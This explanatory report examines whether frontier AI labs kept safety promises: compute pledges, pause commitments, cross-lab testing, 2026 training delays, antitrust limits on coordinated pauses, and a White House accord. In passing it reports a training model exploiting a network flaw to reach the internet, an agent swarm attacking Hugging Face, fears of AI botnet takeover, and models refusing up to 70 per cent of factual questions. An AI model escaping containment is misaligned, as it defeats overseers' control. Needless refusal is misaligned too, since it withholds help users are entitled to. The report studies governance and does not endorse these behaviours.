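Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety details about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the first release experimental, replied that it was honouring them, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

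An auditor could settle more of these disputes if companies turned their promises into specific procedures. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how reviewers in finance check "controls", concrete steps that a company has to follow. A promise to assess risks before release might become a rule that no model is released without a signed test report. A reviewer could then pick ten releases and ask to see the reports. The reports would show whether the company ran its tests, though not whether the tests were good.

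### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and alignment researchers need a lot of it for experiments.

The promise was harder to check than the figure made it seem, because OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured, or whether the work would get a fifth of it every year or a fifth spread over the four years.

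In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had just resigned. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. The company very probably broke its promise. It could still have met its target by giving the compute to other alignment researchers before July 2027, but it doesn't appear to have published any figures showing that it did.

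Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the compute it set aside would soon have been a small part of its total. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or roughly 2 per cent of the 2025 capacity. If OpenAI had promised a fixed share of all its compute, the amount would have grown with the company, and an auditor could have checked it against records of who used which chips.

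### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards for more capable models.

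Anthropic's promise of restraint was the most precise that any frontier developer had made. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model still needed about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test would therefore still be short of that level at the next, after at most a fourfold increase. Anthropic would have broken its promise if it had continued training after a warning without the required safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

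Anthropic ran the tests itself, so outsiders had to trust its account of the results. In October 2024 it reported several lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area hadn't been designed to provide the sixfold margin. These failures were small, and Anthropic's volunteering them is some evidence that it took the policy seriously. But other labs learned of them only when Anthropic chose to publish them.

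In May 2025 the policy also led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. The policy doesn't appear to have ever required Anthropic to pause.

Anthropic loosened some of its promises as they came closer to applying. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, about two months before it activated ASL-3, arguing that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in levels. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on such attacks. Each change had a reasonable explanation, but a rival would notice the timing.

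### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The policy describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that, in a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

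In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but ambiguous results couldn't do that. The company also said that it might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

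This last reason is the strongest. A promise to pause until the company achieved something impossible would be a promise to stop indefinitely while its competitors continued. The ambiguity is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because the previous version of the policy required Anthropic to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The ambiguity therefore made the promise harder to keep, but what Anthropic should do was still clear.

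The argument about competition is sound as game theory, since a lab that holds back alone gets the worst payoff in both games described earlier. But Anthropic knew about competitors in 2023, when it wrote in the first version of its policy that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous too.

Critics saw the change as a matter of trust. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all labs' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 submission to the British government, described the pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times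 that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. An employee who defended the new version conceded that people could easily have gotten this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

Anthropic followed its own rules for amending its 2023 policy, but it made a change that it had led people not to expect. The policy allowed the board to amend it, as long as the company published each change before acting on it. But it also said that most changes would be incremental, and it mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that even the milder situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals didn't, had not yet arisen.

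An open withdrawal is much better for a rival than a secret breach, because the rival can respond. But a promise that the company can withdraw at any time offers little protection. A country that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice. Anthropic's policy had no minimum notice period, so another lab that was holding back because of it might have had no time to adjust.

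### When a rival releases without safeguards

Anthropic's policy already had an escape clause before version 3.0, and OpenAI's had one too. The table shows what the two companies have said they would do if a competitor went ahead with a dangerous model.

| Policy | If a rival goes ahead without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No relaxation, except in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments |
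| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax its requirements, if it first confirms that the risk has changed, says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No promise to delay, unless it has a significant lead or all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk |

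Without such a clause, a lab that keeps expensive safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. Knowing that other labs will respond in kind can also discourage the first breach, because the careless lab would keep its advantage only until the others followed. Responding in kind is sensible in an assurance game. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the clause would limit a careful lab's exposure.

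Each lab with such a clause risks becoming like Developer B in the earlier chain of ten defections, ready to follow after seeing a single breach. After one careless release, the others could all relax, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone.

Anthropic's 2025 clause was especially easy to trigger because it applied even if a rival was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Anthropic could therefore have lowered its safeguards because of a possibly mistaken forecast about another company's unreleased model. OpenAI's clause is safer because it requires an actual release and rules out lowering safeguards to match the worst competitor's.

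Anthropic justified its clause by saying that if someone else had already created the danger, its own contribution would be small. How true this is depends on the danger. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second one. But if the danger is that a model escapes human control, each additional model adds to the risk. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a second model raises the total risk from 2 per cent to almost 4 per cent. So the clause is fairly reasonable for safeguards against misuse, but much less so for precautions against losing control of AI.

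Version 3.0 reversed the default. In 2025 Anthropic would keep its safeguards unless a rival's behaviour gave it a reason not to. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similarly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor close to building one can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This conditional commitment would be hard to trigger, because Anthropic is free to proceed if it lacks such evidence about even one of those competitors.

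Neither situation covers a close race against a rival whose safety measures are weak or unknown, which is the case people worry about most. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic could therefore still pause in such a race, but a rival couldn't rely on it to do so.

### Tests and information that labs have shared

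Labs have had more success with cooperation that requires little sacrifice. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. Each company switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, while o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes.

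Each company let its main competitor publish unflattering findings, which took some trust. The exercise went ahead despite a quarrel that summer, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models and accused OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. However, both companies tested only models that were already on sale, so the results could show how well a rival's safeguards worked but not whether the rival had held anything back.

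In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts at misuse, and worrying new abilities. Labs that learn about an attack from a competitor can fix their own models sooner, and a company that shares nothing may soon receive nothing. Outsiders can't tell how well this works because the companies don't publish what they share, and a lab could keep its most serious problem to itself without anyone noticing.

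### The pauses of 2026

By the end of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had actually delayed frontier training.

| When | What stopped | Reason given | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Some frontier training at OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks for one kind of training |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training got access to the internet | 11 days |
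| September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | No end date given |
| November | Initial training of Anthropic's next flagship model | Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's own accidents prompted the first two. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the August slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, new monitoring of the company's systems had a compute overhead of about 20 per cent. That is roughly the size of the fifth of its compute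 that OpenAI had promised alignment researchers three years earlier.

Astra also tested a promise. OpenAI's 2025 rules required it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed down, rewrote the rules, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and released it in September with its most dangerous hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. If the new safeguards were adequate, OpenAI kept its promise, but it wrote the standard while deciding whether the model met it.

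The second stop followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. The stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In a statement covered by РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI later described the stop as a sacrifice made despite losing ground to competitors. It probably did lose some ground, but a company whose model has just escaped has its own strong reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits and of another escape. Rivals therefore shouldn't conclude from this that OpenAI would stop for 11 days to keep an agreement.

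OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The model had done worse in safety tests than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back such models as a way of pacing development. This looks like restraint, because no accident forced the decision and releasing the model might have been profitable. But businesses are also less likely to want a model that behaves unsafely, and to that extent OpenAI was only delaying a faulty product.

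Anthropic's training delay is the clearest case of a company holding back without an accident prompting it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, until January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

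The delay was only a partial pause, because smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. The claim also comes from Anthropic itself, but it deserves more weight than an ordinary blog post because Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and a listed company can be sued for misleading investors about something so important.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In November, it delayed its next flagship model, though no promise seems to have required it to. The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it had kept the freedom to be careful. It also shows that a written policy may be of little use in predicting what a lab will do.

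OpenAI and Anthropic delayed to meet their own standards, which may protect the public. None of these delays depended on a rival's actions or fulfilled a promise to a rival. Competitors can learn from them that a frontier lab can stop for several weeks and survive, but they learn much less about whether a lab would stop if it thought its own models were safe and only another company was worried.

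### Silence, late disclosure and resignations

Researchers at rival labs often judge a company by what its former staff say. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. The agreements also barred them from saying that they had signed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms.

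Until the agreements became public, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was satisfied with OpenAI's safety work or protecting a large sum of money. Once they were public, past silence was worthless as evidence. At least one researcher who had planned to leave quietly spoke out because the agreements had destroyed his trust in the company's leaders. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. That made his criticism a costly signal of a kind that companies rarely send.

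Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements. Its policy now rules out terms that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This promise is useful because former employees can easily expose a breach if they are willing to risk a dispute with the company.

Late disclosure can harm trust even when nobody has broken an explicit promise. In December 2024, mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath, a test of AI's mathematical ability, learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but the contributors had no chance to ask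 for better assurances before they did the work.

In September 2026, OpenAI's Dean Ball told Axios that the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious accidents, and that it was not the only company without one. Without a fixed reporting deadline, a rival can't tell whether a company that reports nothing for a month has had no accidents.

The resignations continued in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning about the danger. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He could say this and stay at the company, which suggests that Anthropic's staff are fairly free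 to speak and that the company is easier to trust on disclosure, though not necessarily on safety.

No survey shows how much these events changed what researchers at one lab expect of another. Resignations are also ambiguous evidence, since a lab that hires many people who worry about AI will probably have more of them quit in protest. But if cautious people keep leaving a lab, it may become less cautious, and its rivals would then be right to trust it less.

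### Which promises held

Labs have mostly kept promises that required fairly little of them and that they could carry out alone, such as testing models and publishing the results, though sometimes late. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards required more, and the company still put them in place. Exchanges between labs have also worked when each side quickly got something back.

Labs have a poor record on promises that would have taken a large share of their compute or put their lead at risk. OpenAI very probably didn't deliver the 20 per cent of compute it had promised, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. Both companies also revised their safety rules as their models approached the capability levels where the rules would apply. Some revision is inevitable, because nobody can write good rules for models that don't exist yet. But a rival has to allow for it, and should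 trust a lab's promise to run a test next month more than its promise to stop training at some future level of danger.

No frontier lab is publicly known to have promised a named rival that it would pause if the rival did the same, so how labs would treat such a promise is unknown. They might take it more seriously than a policy they wrote for themselves, because the rival would be watching and could respond. The record suggests that an outside body should decide when the promise applies, and that any lab that wants to withdraw should have to give months of notice and keep the promise until the notice period ends.

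## What stands in the way of an agreement to slow down?

By late 2026 the heads of several frontier labs had said that AI should advance more slowly, but no labs were known to have agreed to slow down together. Distrust is only part of the reason, as American competition law may also forbid the promises that would let rival labs trust one another.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who founded a competing lab, xAI, the same year. No lab paused, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that none could be confident the others would follow. The letter said that a pause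 should be verifiable and include every key developer, but it offered no way to check whether labs had paused and no joint agreement for them to sign.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

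These explanations call for different remedies. If Felstead is right, the labs were in something like an assurance game, and a contract that bound nobody until everyone had signed might have produced a pause. If most labs' leaders agreed with Amodei, they didn't want a joint pause enough for trust to matter. We can't tell from the letter which explanation is right, because it never gave the labs a way to pause together. Amodei, at least, now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

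### Anthropic's conditions

In June 2026, four months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The essay said it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. As Felstead quotes it, a credible pause would need:

- several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, that agree to stop under the same conditions
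- a way for each lab to verify that the others have stopped
- agreed rules on what triggers the pause and what ends it
- someone to adjudicate

Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would" slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is a prediction, which is weaker than a promise. The statement names no rivals and leaves open what the trigger should be and who should judge, so a rival that wanted to accept the offer had no agreement to sign. Anthropic also acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical skill to decide when a model is too dangerous.

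The demand that labs in several countries take part is understandable, since Anthropic feared that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up. But the demand gives each of those labs something close to a veto, as the nuclear test ban treaty does for each of the 44 countries it names.

### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government help with an international project to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter didn't ask for a pause, so an employee could sign it without thinking that labs should slow down yet. Some signers did think so. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and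 said that survival depended on coordinating to slow it. Altman was more tentative, saying the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

Amodei went further in September. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, which a lab can adopt alone. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Labs would keep training models throughout but take enough time to make each one safe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

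According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, his competitors Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all quickly expressed support. Apart from Altman's pledge to admit evaluators, their support committed them to very little.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, didn't endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. He thought refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe was different from giving up on better cars. If he's right, labs don't need an agreement. But the Hugging Face attack fits his argument poorly, because the victim was a bystander to OpenAI's test, not a customer choosing between products. Even if he's wrong, his position is still a problem, because labs that might trust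 one another have to consider what Meta will do.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". So the plan's second step began without the government support that Amodei had said it would need.

### How a coordinated pause would work

The most developed proposal for a joint pause comes from two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead describes it, it has five steps:

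1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive a notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find a way to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose Lab A tests a new model and finds that it can break into hospital networks without help. Lab A stops developing it and tells the others. Labs B and C are building models of about the same ability, so they stop too. Over the next two months, researchers develop and test a safeguard, and all three labs resume development when their models pass testing.

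This is much closer to the recombinant DNA moratorium than the 2023 letter was. The pause covers a particular danger, is triggered by a test result, and has a defined way to end. Lab A also has less reason to hide a bad result than if it had to stop alone, because its rivals can't use the pause to overtake it.

Labs B and C have the opposite incentive. They have to stop because another lab's model failed, so they will want to argue that their own models aren't similar to it. Settling that argument may require them to reveal how they train their models. A lab that is falling behind might welcome a failed test, since it would halt the leaders as well. The scheme also depends on tests with clear results, which Anthropic found hard to design for biological weapons.

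### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, which means that courts won't consider any justification. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

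The danger of a lawsuit depends on how firmly the labs bind themselves. Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

| Version | What holds a lab to the pause | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because the labs have agreed on nothing |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract between each lab and one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Higher, because one lab's failure still cuts another's output |
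| Formal agreement | A promise to the other labs | Highest, with a risk of being illegal *per se* |
| Law passed by Congress | Government penalties | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause is lawful because each lab decides for itself, but that also means it gives rivals little assurance. A chief executive who recommends a pause still has to be careful, because a public statement can be treated as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Department of Justice, took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war.

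With a shared auditor, no lab makes a promise to another, but courts can still infer an agreement between competitors who all deal with the same middleman. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouses. Part of the evidence was that the toy makers would go along only if their competitors did. A lab that promises to pause if others do is making the same kind of conditional commitment. The condition makes the promise safe for the lab to give, but a plaintiff could quote it as proof of a conspiracy.

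Labs can also make a pause believable by notifying one another of failed tests, checking on one another and agreeing on consequences for cheating. But each of these leaves a record of an agreement and its terms, a problem Felstead calls the "real quagmire".

### Could labs defend a pause in court?

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise for itself.

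Antitrust law might allow an agreement to slow down. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no dealings with the labs. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He thinks the law already protects them as "ancillary restraints", which are limits on competition that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. The Supreme Court has accepted a similar argument in sport, where teams have to agree on rules before there can be any games to sell. A lab would need to show that safe AI depends on coordination in the same way, and its opponents could cite Zuckerberg's view that each company can manage alone.

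A lab's lawyers may object to a pause even if the lab has a good chance of winning in court, because successful plaintiffs in competition cases get triple damages. If customers proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion, the labs could owe $6 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to.

In the assurance game used earlier, a lab gets 4 if a joint agreement to hold back takes effect and 2 if everyone races, so it has good reason to sign. If the legal risk of signing lowers the lab's expected payoff by 2.5, the lab gets only 1.5 from the agreement and does better by racing. Legal risk can therefore prevent an agreement even between labs that trust each other completely.

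Besides lawsuits over competition, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists risks involving trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders. The last risk should be smaller at Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit.

### Do labs need an exemption?

Amodei wrote in September that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the request seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

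Several people who know the law well have said that labs don't need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

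These replies mostly concern a different kind of cooperation from an agreement to slow down. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. A lab can probably rely on that to warn a rival about a new way of attacking its models. But the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Lehane's claim about conversations is therefore compatible with Amodei's view that limits on pace are legally difficult.

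John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the labs made matters worse by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output. He suggested that the labs work on shared safety procedures and let slower releases follow as a side effect. This would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't help much if the labs' emails showed that their aim was delay.

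Shared safety standards can also create legal risk. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, warned that labs could get into trouble by jointly agreeing not to adopt safety measures. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A common safety standard therefore has to leave every lab free to exceed it. An American antitrust exemption wouldn't protect labs from such fines in Europe.

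### Ways to make an agreement lawful

The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on how competitors could work together in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but hadn't issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Felstead had proposed in Lawfare that new guidance should promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), makes the same case for joint testing and pooled resources, which would be easier to approve than a pause.

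Without waiting for general guidance, labs could submit Alaga and Schuett's scheme to the Justice Department's business-review process, in which companies describe a plan and the department says whether it would currently challenge it. A favourable answer would be valuable, but customers and state governments could still sue.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and, if the ventures register, limits the damages they may have to pay. Labs could probably use it for joint work on alignment. The Act is much less suited to an agreement among labs to stop developing their own products, which is presumably why Holland & Knight say it gives only partial protection.

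The cleanest solution is for Congress to require a pause when a model reaches a defined level of danger. Labs would then have less need to trust one another's promises, because the government would punish any lab that broke the rule. Felstead thought in June that this was also the least likely solution in the near term.

### Is it a cartel?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption from antitrust law at the same time. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the exemption request a pretext for building a cartel, a group of companies that agree to limit competition so they can all earn more. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

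People have good reason to be suspicious of an agreement among labs to slow down. Frontier labs spend billions on each new model mainly because their rivals do. If they all agreed to slow down, each could keep selling its current models and spend less on the next one, which is how a cartel makes money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only large companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation, and that it might suppress open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's. Labs that help set a safety threshold could choose one that their own models pass and a competitor's doesn't.

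In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company they depend on. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have power because the government sends them and can impose huge fines.

Whether the cartel charge holds depends on how the rule is designed. If a rule applied only to models more capable than any now on sale, the leaders would have to slow down first, and a company like Cohere could use the time to catch up. But requiring every developer to pay for the same audits, however weak its models, would protect the leaders in the way Gomez fears.

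It also matters who sets the thresholds. If a public agency does, labs can't adjust them to suit themselves, though they may lobby the agency. Felstead, who wants to make a pause legal, agrees with the critics that labs shouldn't get a general exemption. He wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. One obvious condition would be to exclude discussions of price and customers.

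Neither side can settle the question by pointing to motives. A lab that sincerely feared a catastrophe and a lab that wanted less competition would both ask for a slowdown, and the engineers' case suggests that a court would treat them the same way.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

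1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

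A company could satisfy all four layers of the accord and still train its next model as fast as it liked. The accord could still help build trust, because a rival might feel safer knowing that an outsider had checked a lab's controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but it names no auditor, sets no deadline and has no penalties.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States examines the accord's wording. The accord says "we believe each company should" adopt the controls. The official says government lawyers would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such a statement false. The companies use the firmer word "will" when they say they will meet regularly to set standards.

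Those meetings could raise the competition problem again. A president's approval doesn't make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval didn't excuse a scheme by oil companies to prop up prices.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes the cartel charge against the accord itself. It claims that the signatories gave up nothing because they already had all four layers. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. If that happened, the six companies would have written the rules in advance, and smaller developers would have to pay to catch up.

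### Could consumer law enforce it?

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken safety promise might count as deception. A statement about what companies "should" do is a weak basis for a case, but the accord also says that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If one of the six companies never appointed an outside auditor, the FTC could argue that this sentence was misleading. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions, which would be easier if the company had advertised its audits to customers.

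The FTC's first case against a company usually ends in an order to behave better, and the large fines come if the company breaks that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. An order requiring a lab to keep its auditor could therefore make a voluntary promise expensive to break.

The FTC's Ferguson has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the government's new Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the Force is due to report within 120 days of Trump's announcing it on 4 October, which would be around the start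 of February 2027.

Consumer law can hold a company to what it has said, but it can't create a duty to slow down that no company has accepted. The threat of enforcement might also lead a cautious lawyer to make the company's next promise vaguer.

### The proposals of November 2026

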